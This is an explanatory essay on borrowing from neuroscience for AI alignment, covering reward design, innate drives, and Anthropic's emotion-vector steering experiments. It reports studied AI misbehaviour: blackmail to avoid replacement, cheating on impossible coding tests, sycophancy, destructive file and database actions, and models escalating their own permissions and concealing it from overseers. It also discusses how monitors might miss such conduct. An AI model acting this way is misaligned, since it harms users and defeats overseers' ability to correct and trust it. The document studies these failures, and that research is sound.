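| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x, capped at 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
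| 10√x | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Minus the distance from 100 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the concave reward, each extra paperclip always adds something, but a small penalty is enough to stop the agent. With a penalty of 0.45 points per paperclip, it would stop after about 123. Concave rewards also encourage balance. If an agent divides 10 units between two goals and its reward is the sum of the units, every division scores the same. If its reward is the sum of their square roots, an even split scores 4.47 and putting everything into one goal scores 3.16. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training language models with concave rewards for this reason, but they have not tested whether this would prevent the failures in BioBlue.

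Unlike a capped reward, a set point gives an agent a reason to correct an excess. This is useful for a heater or a drug pump, where too much is as dangerous as too little, but it can be harmful in other tasks. An agent with a set point of 100 paperclips that finds 103 has a reason to destroy three, while an agent with a capped reward would leave them alone. A cap makes more sense than a set point for a coding agent that deletes files, because deleting too few is rarely dangerous.

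## Innate drives and the design of reward functions

Caps and set points limit how far an agent pursues a goal, but they don't improve the goal itself. Some researchers hope biology can help with that too. People learn to play chess and run companies, yet hunger, pain and affection still shape what they want. Much of this influence seems to come from a few small, evolutionarily old brain regions, which act partly through hormones and are far less capable than the rest of the brain. People who want to control AI systems more capable than themselves would like to know how such simple circuits influence the rest of the brain.

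### A teacher inside the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that come from the genes. It runs reflexes and sends the learning subsystem signals that mark experiences as good or bad. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, reports Byrnes's estimate that 96 per cent of the brain learns from scratch.

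In AI terms, the steering subsystem supplies the reward function, the rule that turns events into rewards. Even a very short rule can determine almost everything a system learns to do. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. With the two numbers swapped, the same program would learn to lose very effectively.

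Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the review, discusses Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk and argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which signals should drive learning. A reward for surviving and having offspring would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead produced many intermediate rewards, including for food, warmth, play and exploration. These differ between species, so young squirrels attend to acorns and human babies to faces and voices.

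Byrnes wants researchers to work out the innate drives behind human kindness and moral feeling, "make some edits", and build the result into AI. The edits are important because people also have innate drives towards aggression and status.

### Many kinds of cell

If the steering subsystem consists of many separate rules, it should need many specialised kinds of cell, whereas a general learning system could repeat a few. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) finds this pattern in recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring regions have the greatest variety. Different areas of cortex do very different jobs with largely the same cell types.

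Chen and Macosko describe the difference with power laws, in which the number of cell types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. Ten times as many neurons would bring about twice as many types if the exponent were 0.3, and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2. The exponent is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. Chen and Macosko liken the steering regions to the "business logic" of a commercial program, the part that lists particular rules such as tax codes.

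The cell counts are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, would need specialised cells even if they taught the cortex nothing, because the brainstem has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. Experiments that stimulate cells give more direct evidence about drives. Activating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching or nausea, and electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made people feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain and thank him for help with the writing, so their article is not independent support for that division, although the atlases are.

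### From a spider to a friend

The steering subsystem has no concept of a friend or a colleague. The cortex learns those concepts during life, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes tries to explain how an innate drive could still respond to those learned concepts.

He starts with a spider. The brainstem contains a crude detector for scuttling shapes, which sets off alarm. It also fires at centipedes and misses spiders that keep still. When it fires, the person's eyes and attention turn to the spider, so the cortex drops whatever daydream it was having and represents the spider instead. A small learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, then learns which patterns in the cortex go with alarm. Suppose w is the strength of the link from the concept "spider" to alarm, and each sighting changes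 it by

w ← w + α(1 − w)

With a learning rate of 0.5, three sightings raise w from 0 to 0.875. After that, hearing "there's a spider behind you" is enough to cause alarm. Without the shift of attention, the predictor would have linked alarm to the daydream.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent might also avoid an unseen spider at first, because the situation resembles one in which it sees a spider. But its detector can't fire at something out of view, so the reward is 0. If its estimate starts at −1 and its learning rate is 0.5, three such experiences shrink the estimate to −0.125. The agent learns that it can avoid the negative reward by closing its eyes. In Byrnes's scheme, the predictor feeds into the reward, so merely knowing about the spider brings a negative reward every time and the estimate doesn't fade. The predictor also stops learning when the person isn't attending to what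 they see, which keeps unseen spiders from erasing what it has learned. *Reward Function Design* calls this "generalization upstream of the reward signals".

His account of social drives adds several steps:

1. Crude detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that another person is there. A predictor extends this signal to thoughts about people who are absent.
2. The signal briefly turns attention away from the body's own sensations. The cortex then represents whatever feeling fits the other person, such as stress if Zoe looks stressed.
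3. A predictor that learned to recognise feelings from the person's own experience picks up this representation. Because the signal for another person is on, the steering subsystem treats the feeling as Zoe's.
4. The steering subsystem turns Zoe's pleasure or displeasure into a reward, which depends on whether she counts as a friend and on how much the encounter matters.

The last step amounts roughly to

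reward = f × a × p

where f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, a is the person's arousal, which rises with the stakes, and p is how pleased the other person seems. If Zoe is a friend in pain, with p = −0.8 and a = 1, the reward is −0.8, which is compassion. If she is an enemy, it is +0.8, which is spite. An AI agent with a faithful copy of this circuit would gain from the suffering of anyone it classed as an enemy, so a designer would have to stop f from going below zero.

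It would be hard to copy human compassion into an AI without the desire to be liked if, as Byrnes argues, the same circuit produces both. In his account, the circuit responds most strongly when another person is thinking about you, as during eye contact. Someone whose circuit rarely responds at other times should care more about approval than about other people's welfare. An AI assistant deals with its users almost entirely while they are addressing it. If Byrnes is right, a copied circuit should lead the assistant to seek approval, perhaps by flattery, more than to care how its users fare. An engineer who knew the circuit only as "artificial compassion" would be unlikely to predict this, but a trial could show whether it happens.

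Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which cells carry the signal for another person. Rats free trapped companions they feel friendly towards, but he notes that a simpler rule, such as a reward for hearing a happy squeak, might explain this.

Songbirds offer firmer evidence that a brain can generate rewards from something it has learned. As Marblestone explains, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Because genes could not have contained the older bird's song, the bird had to learn it, but genes could still produce a bird that judges its own singing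 against what it has learned.

### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Most artificial reward functions depend only on behaviour that someone can observe. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying then becomes a penalty for being caught lying. Suppose a coding agent loses 10 points whenever its overseers notice that it has destroyed a file. If they notice 60 per cent of the time, the agent loses an average of 6 points per destroyed file. If it hides the damage so well that they notice only 5 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 0.5 points, so training favours hiding the damage.

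Human social drives also respond to thoughts, which is why people can feel ashamed of something nobody will discover. An AI version would need a predictor that reads the agent's internal activations and changes the reward when the agent considers hiding damage. This is the best design idea in Byrnes's account, because it gives a reason to expect good behaviour when no one is watching.

It has an obvious weakness, which Byrnes acknowledges. Training tends to make an agent exploit any error in its reward function, including the predictor's failure to recognise a harmful thought. Engineers could stop adjusting the agent's desires before it learns to do this, but the agent might then be left with desires that don't fit new situations. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

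People sometimes defeat their own innate rewards. For example, some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, because they have learned to value staying sober. Most of us would call that self-control, but an engineer who had given an AI agent a drive to be careful would not want the agent to find an equivalent way to switch the drive off.

### A drive that arrives at puberty

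Beren Millidge (2022), in *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, argues that hormones can help give a brain a new goal even though they reach many cells at once and carry little information. The example is sexual motivation, which becomes strong at puberty, after the brain has spent a decade learning from experiences that evolution could not control. The drive usually appears before any sexual experience, so trial and error can't fully explain it, and hormones cause many of the changes. Millidge calls this an "existence proof" that a channel carrying little information can install a robust drive in a brain that has already learned a great deal.

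By a rough calculation, the hormone's level carries too little information to specify a concept. If cells could distinguish 16 levels, the level would carry 4 bits, but picking out one concept from a million takes about 20. The rest must already be in the circuits that receive the hormone, in their receptors, connections and crude detectors. Chen and Macosko similarly describe puberty as a change in the strengths of competing drives within the steering subsystem, like new values for variables in an existing program.

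Engineers could copy this arrangement by preparing a drive during training and strengthening it later with a single number, perhaps when an agent gains access to customers' records. But sending a new number to a trained agent would not give it a goal unless part of the agent already responded to that number.

Readers of Millidge's essay objected that people learn about sex from others and from fiction before they experience it. Millidge agreed that culture shapes the concept the sex drive attaches to, but held that the drive itself is innate. In an AI, a drive that relies on learned concepts will similarly depend on the training data that produced them.

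The sex drive also often fails to lead to reproduction, which evolution selected it for. Contraception has largely separated sex from having children, but people still want sex. Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, describes a common argument: people do what feels good, birth rates are falling, and so evolution failed to align them with reproduction. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests, half in jest, that research on fetishes could teach us something about AI alignment. In a fetish, the drive has attached to something that plays no part in reproduction.

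Suppose engineers give an agent a drive to keep its users satisfied, as a stand-in for their welfare. Millidge's example suggests that such a drive could last, while falling birth rates suggest that it could stop serving users' welfare when circumstances change. Chen and Macosko describe a similar failure in caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day. The plants they eat respond to temperature, so climate change has created a mismatch between the migration and the plants' growth, but the caribou still rely on day length. A lasting drive is an advantage only if its target is right or people can still change it.

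### How much evolution's record is worth

Genes are far simpler and slower than the brains they help to build, yet those brains mostly do things that spread the genes. Biomimetic design, which borrows engineering solutions from living things, treats this as a version of the AI alignment problem that nature has partly solved. One lesson is to avoid a single master goal. Animals have separate drives for food, safety, mates and offspring, which respond to cues they can detect at the time, and they don't calculate how many descendants each action will bring.

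In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated how such drives might evolve. Each simulated creature had one network that chose its actions and another that judged situations as good or bad. The judging network stayed fixed during a creature's life, but selection changed it over the generations. The first judging networks were so poor that a creature could learn to get better at running towards carnivores.

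Evolution could continue despite any number of such failures, since animals with bad drives died and left fewer offspring. A developer can't rely on trial and error if one failure might do irreversible harm. But the number of failures is little evidence of how hard the problem is, because evolution solves easy problems by trial and error too. Millidge also argues that engineers could study the finished circuits and copy them without repeating their evolution.

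The AI researcher Quintin Pope doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI. He argues that human abilities leapt ahead once culture let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. AI developers already carry learning over from one system to the next, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap. Evolution also shaped human values only indirectly, through the way people learn, while training alters an AI's connections directly.

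If Pope is right, falling birth rates and evolution's successes are both weak evidence about whether AI systems will turn against their training. This objection weakens Byrnes's theory less than other biological arguments because his theory compares AI training with learning during a person's life. In that comparison, evolution corresponds to the programmer who writes the reward function, and the steering subsystem corresponds to the reward function.

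### Missing circuits and unequal power

Copying a drive requires knowing what it rewards, and Mineault and colleagues explain why this is hard to find out. Researchers often compare the activity of artificial networks with brain activity, hoping that the best match will reveal what the brain is trained to do. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English did equally well at matching the brain activity of English speakers who knew no German. Scores on a set of similar comparisons for vision barely improved in six years.

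Inferring rewards from behaviour has a related problem. If a coding agent always asks before deleting a file, it may value the file or the conversation. Dopamine recordings could help to separate such explanations, since rearranging the temporal-difference formula gives

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

If the error δ is 0.3, γ is 1, and value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the reward must have been 0.6. But researchers would have to know both values to calculate the reward, and dopamine signals more than this error.

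Mineault and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach promising, and recommend research on drives that many species share. Since then, Chen and Macosko have set out the argument from cell types, and Byrnes has turned his account of social instincts into a preprint, which he revised in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Neither supplies a reward function that an engineer could use. Byrnes writes that nobody knows the right reward function and that his hypotheses need experimental data. Marblestone expects that mapping the circuits would take very large projects and more than a few years. He adds that even a perfect understanding might not carry over to a superintelligent AI, and that we would learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model if large language models prove to be enough for general intelligence.

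A further objection is that human kindness developed among people of roughly equal power. Someone who mistreats others may lose their help or face their revenge, whereas a very capable AI system might have nothing to fear from anyone. Byrnes's circuit makes this worse, because the agent would care less about people as it gained power over them. He suggests that people react more strongly to a boss's feelings than to a neighbour's because the boss can affect their lives more, which raises *a* in the formula. If users can shut an agent down and *a* is 1, hurting them might reduce its reward by 0.8. If they lose that power and *a* drops to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.08, and a gain of 0.5 from finishing a task now outweighs it.

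A designer could address this by fixing *a* at 1 for everyone. The resulting circuit would probably be safer than the original, which shows that a faithful copy has little value for its own sake. But no animal has such a circuit, so the designer could not use evidence from animals to judge whether it works.

### What people have built

In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model of how infants could learn about hands and eyes from a simple innate cue. The model detects events in which one object makes another move, and labels the likely cause a "hand". It then uses a face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands to learn to tell where someone is looking. The model supports the idea that a crude signal can train a rich concept, but it does not model caring about hands or people.

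Mineault and colleagues also describe a plan for "AI domestication". Agents would train on a sequence of tasks that follows the main stages of animal evolution, from moving around to cooperating, in the hope that the agents come to share basic social responses with people, as dogs do. The plan, which is still a proposal, includes tests of whether agents can balance competing goals.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes giving AI agents a separate drive, the "id", that influences whether they continue, stop or change what they are doing. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to do the task. Developers currently write most of the rules for stopping and retrying by hand.

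The experiment behind the proposal used a simulated body searching for food in a virtual dish, not a language model. In most versions, a controller with 20 adjustable numbers helped steer the body. Each controller had a limited lifespan and aged 20 times more slowly near food. A controller that spent half its time near food would last 1.9 times as long as one that never reached it, and one that spent 90 per cent of its time there would last 6.9 times as long. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen survivor took over the same body. Controllers that spent more time near food therefore left more copies, although none received a reward.

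| Conditions in the dish | What happened |
|---|---|
| A guidance signal gives the food's rough position | Controllers evolved a constant backward push that used no senses |
| The guidance signal is out of date | Controllers evolved to use a food sensor and spent 68 to 86 per cent of the time near food |
| The food sensor's left and right are swapped | Controllers that could still evolve recovered, while frozen ones spent less than 1 per cent of the time near food |
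| Another source becomes the food | Evolving controllers spent 54 to 80 per cent of the time near food, and frozen ones 17 to 43 per cent |

In the second case, the best constant push reached 40.5 per cent and Shkolnikov's hand-designed controller reached 67.4 per cent, so evolution helped. But the clock rule takes the place of a reward. Shkolnikov accepts that it sets a standard of fitness for the population, even though no controller ever receives it. Each condition also had only three independent runs.

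The greater limitation for the steering theory is that the experiment had no capable learner to steer. It is a small model of evolution, and Shkolnikov states that it tests neither the combination of id and ego nor the safeguards around them. The backward push is still a useful warning. It kept the body too slow to turn, which nobody had intended, and it spread because this kept controllers near food. A drive that favours whatever lasts could also produce unintended behaviour in a deployed agent, and Shkolnikov warns that this behaviour might include breaking a safety rule.

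### A test for a copied drive

Byrnes's spider example suggests a way to test whether a copied drive generalises. Suppose engineers want a coding agent to avoid destroying people's work. They build a crude detector that fires when a user complains about a deleted file. They then train a predictor to recognise patterns in the agent's activations that accompany such complaints, and they lower the reward when it finds them. The baseline agent has the same detector and the same amount of training, but the complaints lower its reward directly.

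Next, the engineers give both agents chances to finish faster by overwriting a database, which nobody will ever complain about. Both may refuse at first because overwriting resembles deleting, so the important result is what they do after hundreds of unpunished chances. The baseline should gradually learn that silent damage brings no penalty, as the ordinary agent learned about the spider behind it. If the copied drive works as intended, its agent should keep refusing, even when the damage takes a form that never appeared in training, and should still complete its ordinary work. A version whose predictor reads shuffled activations should fail this test.

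The engineers should also let the agent block users' messages, because an agent that only dislikes complaints has a reason to do so, unlike one that cares about people's work. They can also make the bargains worse step by step, as in a story Byrnes tells about a supernatural being who offers a person secret deals. The first deal would save 100,000 people from HIV in exchange for a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and most people would accept. The deals get worse until the person could get a bubble tea for their spouse by destroying an inhabited planet, which most people would refuse even though nobody would ever know. If the agent accepts each slightly worse bargain because the last one went unpunished, it has learned what its overseers can detect, and the drive has not generalised.

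## Emotion-like signals found inside language models

Reda and El-Metwally chose HELT's six hormones and decided what each should do. Nicholas Sofroniew, Isaac Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had developed while learning to predict text. These signals allow a fairer test of the biological analogy because nobody designed them. The resemblance between "artificial cortisol" and the hormone is deliberate, but if a signal that nobody built has the effects its human namesake would have, the resemblance needs another explanation.

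Researchers found 171 emotion vectors, which are directions in a language model's internal activity that represent emotion concepts such as "desperate" or "calm". They strengthened or weakened some of these vectors to see how the model's behaviour changed.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions. One topic was a tenant who receives an eviction notice. Each story had to convey its emotion without naming it. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, mostly from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

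For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories, starting at the 50th token (a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns probably had nothing to do with emotion.

Suppose the model had only two activations. If they average (5, 7) in desperate stories and (3, 7) in all stories, the "desperate" vector is the difference, (2, 0). The second activation is high in every story, perhaps just because they are stories, so the subtraction removes it.

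Activation steering adds such a vector to the model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs:

activations ← activations + s × L × v

Here v is the emotion vector scaled to a length of 1, L is the usual length of the activations at that layer, and s is the steering strength. If L is 200, a strength of 0.05 moves the activations 10 units towards "desperate", and −0.05 moves them 10 units away.

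The vectors respond to a text's meaning as well as its words. In a user's message about having taken a painkiller, changing only the dose from a safe level to a deadly one raised the activation of the "afraid" vector and lowered that of the "calm" vector.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between every possible pair of 64 activities, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Activities that triggered "blissful" tended to have high ratings, and those that triggered "hostile" tended to have low ones. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 50 per cent chance of being chosen would rise to 77 per cent with the first change and fall to 15 per cent with the second.

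Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activity and the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85). The researchers could therefore predict most of the differences in steering effects from observation alone, which no one has done with an artificial hormone.

### Desperation, calm and cheating

In the best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads in the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In the coding experiment, the model must write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method can. It can either report that the task is impossible or exploit a pattern in the test lists.

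| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version blackmailed no one in this scenario because it too often recognised it as a test, so the figures measure the vector's influence, not how the released model behaves. Anthropic's online summary reports 22 per cent as the blackmail rate across a set of scenarios, but the full paper reports it for this one scenario.

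On seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent as the strength applied to the "desperation" signal increased from −0.1 to +0.1. The 5 per cent rate was measured with desperation strongly suppressed, so it isn't the model's normal rate. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent over the same range.

These results are what we would expect from the comparison with humans. People with no good options are more likely to break rules, and Anthropic's researchers had guessed in advance that the "desperate" vector would be more active in runs with blackmail. Other emotion vectors changed the blackmail rate in different directions, so the rise isn't just an effect of disturbing the network.

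### Results that were harder to predict

Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, but beyond that the rate fell. At a strength of 0.1, the model wrote with such rage that it told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to use as blackmail. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. An engineer who tracked only the blackmail rate would have mistaken both results for safety improvements.

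Reducing the "nervous" signal increased blackmail. The model then wrote confidently and with few moral doubts, and in one run it called its threat "strategic excellence". The "happy" and "sad" signals both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant does not explain the results.

Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also had a drawback, because it made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it should have corrected them. Steering away from these emotions made it harsh. When a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, the normal model politely suggested that this was coincidence. Strengthening "loving" made it call the paintings a "profound gift", while suppressing "calm" made it swear at the user and demand that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

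Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" increased cheating by about the same amount. The model's written reasoning could stay composed when "desperate" was strengthened, but suppressing "calm" led it to write outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and ask openly whether to cheat. In one run with composed reasoning, the model wrote a function that checked only ten numbers in the list before applying a formula, so it would give the wrong total for many ordinary lists.

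These results all have human parallels in hindsight, but the opposite results would have had them too. Rage ruins plans, nerves hold people back, and kind people sometimes flatter, but angry people also carry out threats and nervous people also panic. A fairer test would ask people to guess the direction of each effect from the emotion word before the experiment. With 35 vectors, someone guessing at random would get at least 24 right only about 2 per cent of the time. A second group could guess from a plain description of when each vector is active, to check whether the emotion words improve the guesses.

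Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, describes tests on real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked or altering a live database in response to a question. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action and let the model continue. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

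The researchers call this "somewhat unexpected" and suggest that good moods push the model to act while bad ones make it ruminate, as they do in people. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Calm had prevented cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an engineer might well have chosen it to protect users' files. The two experiments used different models, tasks and exact vectors, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

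### Compared with a neuromodulator

An emotion vector has the feature that made hormones attractive to designers, because one signal influences many kinds of behaviour. "Calm" affects blackmail, cheating, flattery and tone. In most other respects, the resemblance is poor:

| | Neuromodulator in an animal | Emotion vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What carries it | A chemical that spreads between cells | A direction in the activations |
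| How long it lasts | Seconds to hours | The model computes it afresh at each token |
| Whose state it reflects | The animal's own | Whichever character matters to the next words |
| How it acts | Changes how neurons respond to other inputs | Shifts the activations that later layers use |
| Effect on learning | Changes how connections strengthen | None during a conversation, when connections stay fixed |
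| Where it came from | Evolution | Human writing |

The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. They trained a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions a character felt, even when the character hid it or talked about something else. It identified hidden emotions 76 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. Anthropic does not rule out a lasting state in some form that these methods would miss.

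A mood can still carry over, because a mechanism called attention lets a language model use earlier text. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The model's later layers kept the difference throughout the description, and the "happy" signal was much higher before the reply in the "really good" version.

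The model also uses one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other person in the conversation, regardless of which one is the human and which is the assistant. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same vectors. A hormone level, by contrast, describes only the animal whose blood contains it.

When engineers stop steering a model with an emotion vector, the added signal disappears immediately, but the text written under its influence remains for the model to read. The effect of a hormone dose would instead fade gradually. To test whether the text prolongs the effect of steering, engineers could steer an agent towards "desperate" for half a task, stop, and replace its frantic notes with calm paraphrases in some runs. If the agent keeps cheating only in the runs where the frantic notes remain, the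 effect persists through the text and does not decay like a chemical.

### Inheritance from text

Training text connects emotion vectors to human emotions. People wrote about how desperate, calm and angry people behave, and the model learned to predict that writing. Representing how a character feels helps the model predict what the character will do next. When developers later train the model to play an assistant, it can use the same representations for the assistant's next action. The cortisol argument failed partly because no known fact connected the hormone's effect on animals with anything in a coding agent.

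This is the kind of fact about both systems that Norton demands. It also meets Hesse's requirement for a causal connection better than any designed hormone does, because the resemblance doesn't depend on coincidence or a designer's wishes. It gives a reason to expect a "desperate" assistant to cut corners, as desperate characters do in stories. But having a half-life, losing strength after long exposure and needing time to recover are properties that come from glands and receptors, so this fact gives no reason to expect them in the model's signal.

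Evidence from another model supports the inheritance explanation. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Hollowell followed the original method wherever the original paper described it, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Gemma's vectors differed most along a direction that separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and this direction matched people's ratings of the same words with a correlation of 0.72. Even the fixed numbers that Gemma stores for each token before processing any text gave a correlation of 0.48, so a good part of the structure is already present in the vocabulary.

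*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that five small models represent 21 emotions with similar relations to one another. The similarity may come from human language, but shared training methods or network designs could also produce it, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Training models on text that describes emotions differently would be a better test.

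Later training may weaken the inheritance. When Anthropic applied the vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant, the patterns of activity correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. After training, the activity shifted towards gloomier and less exuberant emotions. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during training. A direction can keep its meaning but affect behaviour differently after training, so an engineer would need to repeat the steering tests after each round.

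### Results on open models

The layout of the emotions has replicated well on one dimension. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in two smaller open models, using stories that each model wrote. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) tested steering on nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters.

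| | Models | Match with human valence | Match with human arousal | Effects of steering tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Preferences, blackmail, cheating, sycophancy |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | None |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | None |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | None |
| Jeong | Nine small models | Not measured | Not measured | Emotional tone |

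The figures from van der Ben and colleagues are the highest from any layer and either set of stories, so they somewhat overstate the result. Their arousal figures also depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. When Apertus wrote them instead of Gemma, the figure was no higher than 0.21 for either model tested. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the match appeared only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical figure fell to 0.43.

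Engineers can't assume that the same layer will work in every model. In Gemma-4-E4B, valence was clearest about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, then mostly disappeared from the main direction. In Apertus-8B, it barely appeared in the first half and was strong near the end.

In Jeong's experiments, an independent classifier detected the intended shift in tone in 37 of 40 cases. The extraction method used on Claude did not carry over directly to small models, since none of them placed opposite emotions such as "happy" and "sad" in opposite directions. Small changes in steering strength could have large effects. When Jeong steered GPT-2 towards calm, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. Too much steering made some models repeat themselves or write nonsense, and Qwen models inserted Chinese words with related meanings.

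The effect of steering on fluency also depends on the emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy kept the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. A low cheating rate after strong steering might therefore mean only that the model can no longer write working code.

These studies support the claim that language models represent emotions in similar ways. None of them repeated the blackmail or cheating experiments, so the most important results for control still come from the company that trained the models.

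### Emotions or situations?

The word "emotion" suggests feelings, so Anthropic uses "functional emotions" to avoid implying that the model has any. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this with "memory". A person who remembers something has an experience, but nobody thinks a laptop has one when it retrieves a file. Rust would still prefer another word, though better ones are hard to find.

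The word can also lead people to infer a cause too readily. Rust writes that Claude's "desperate" pattern prompted it to work efficiently when it was running out of its token allowance. In that example, Anthropic's researchers saw the pattern become active as the model wrote about its allowance, but they did not change the pattern to test whether it affected the model's plans.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that the model may represent situations rather than emotions, such as "an agent with few options left" or "an agent hiding a violation from its monitors". Because people describe situations in emotional language, a search for 171 emotions will find directions that partly match these situations. On this view, the "desperate" direction changes behaviour because it is close to the model's representation of a situation, which is the real cause.

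The system card partly supports this objection. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", which are not emotions, reduced destructive actions just as steering towards frustration and paranoia did. Peiris argues that all of them may put the model in a careful, risk-aware context. The non-emotional traits also serve roughly as a matched baseline for the emotional ones. An engineer who wants a careful agent can steer it towards "cautious" and has no obvious reason to make it paranoid.

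Other parts of Peiris's argument are weaker. Peiris finds it odd that the "satisfied" signal rose in Claude Mythos Preview as it presented an incorrect proof, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers. Peiris also expects that if desperation really causes cheating, it should produce visibly desperate behaviour. But people can cheat quietly when desperate, and the rise in cheating is itself a change in behaviour.

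The two views differ most over concealment. Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview twice covered up what they had done. In one case, the model gave itself forbidden permissions using code that disabled itself after running. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic examined these episodes with tools other than emotion vectors and found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in the same episodes. If they stay flat, monitoring them can miss dangerous behavior.

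It is again useful for an engineer to remove the emotion name from a direction. "Direction 38 rises when tests fail, and strengthening it increases cheating" keeps everything the researchers measured. With the emotion words, the engineer can also make 170 guesses about what other directions might do. These guesses help in deciding what to test next, but they still need to be tested.

### Emotion vectors as an alarm

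Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors while a model works and examining its output more closely when activity on the desperation or panic vectors spikes. A single monitor could detect many kinds of misbehaviour that no one had thought to list, and it could catch some cheating even when the model's text sounds calm.

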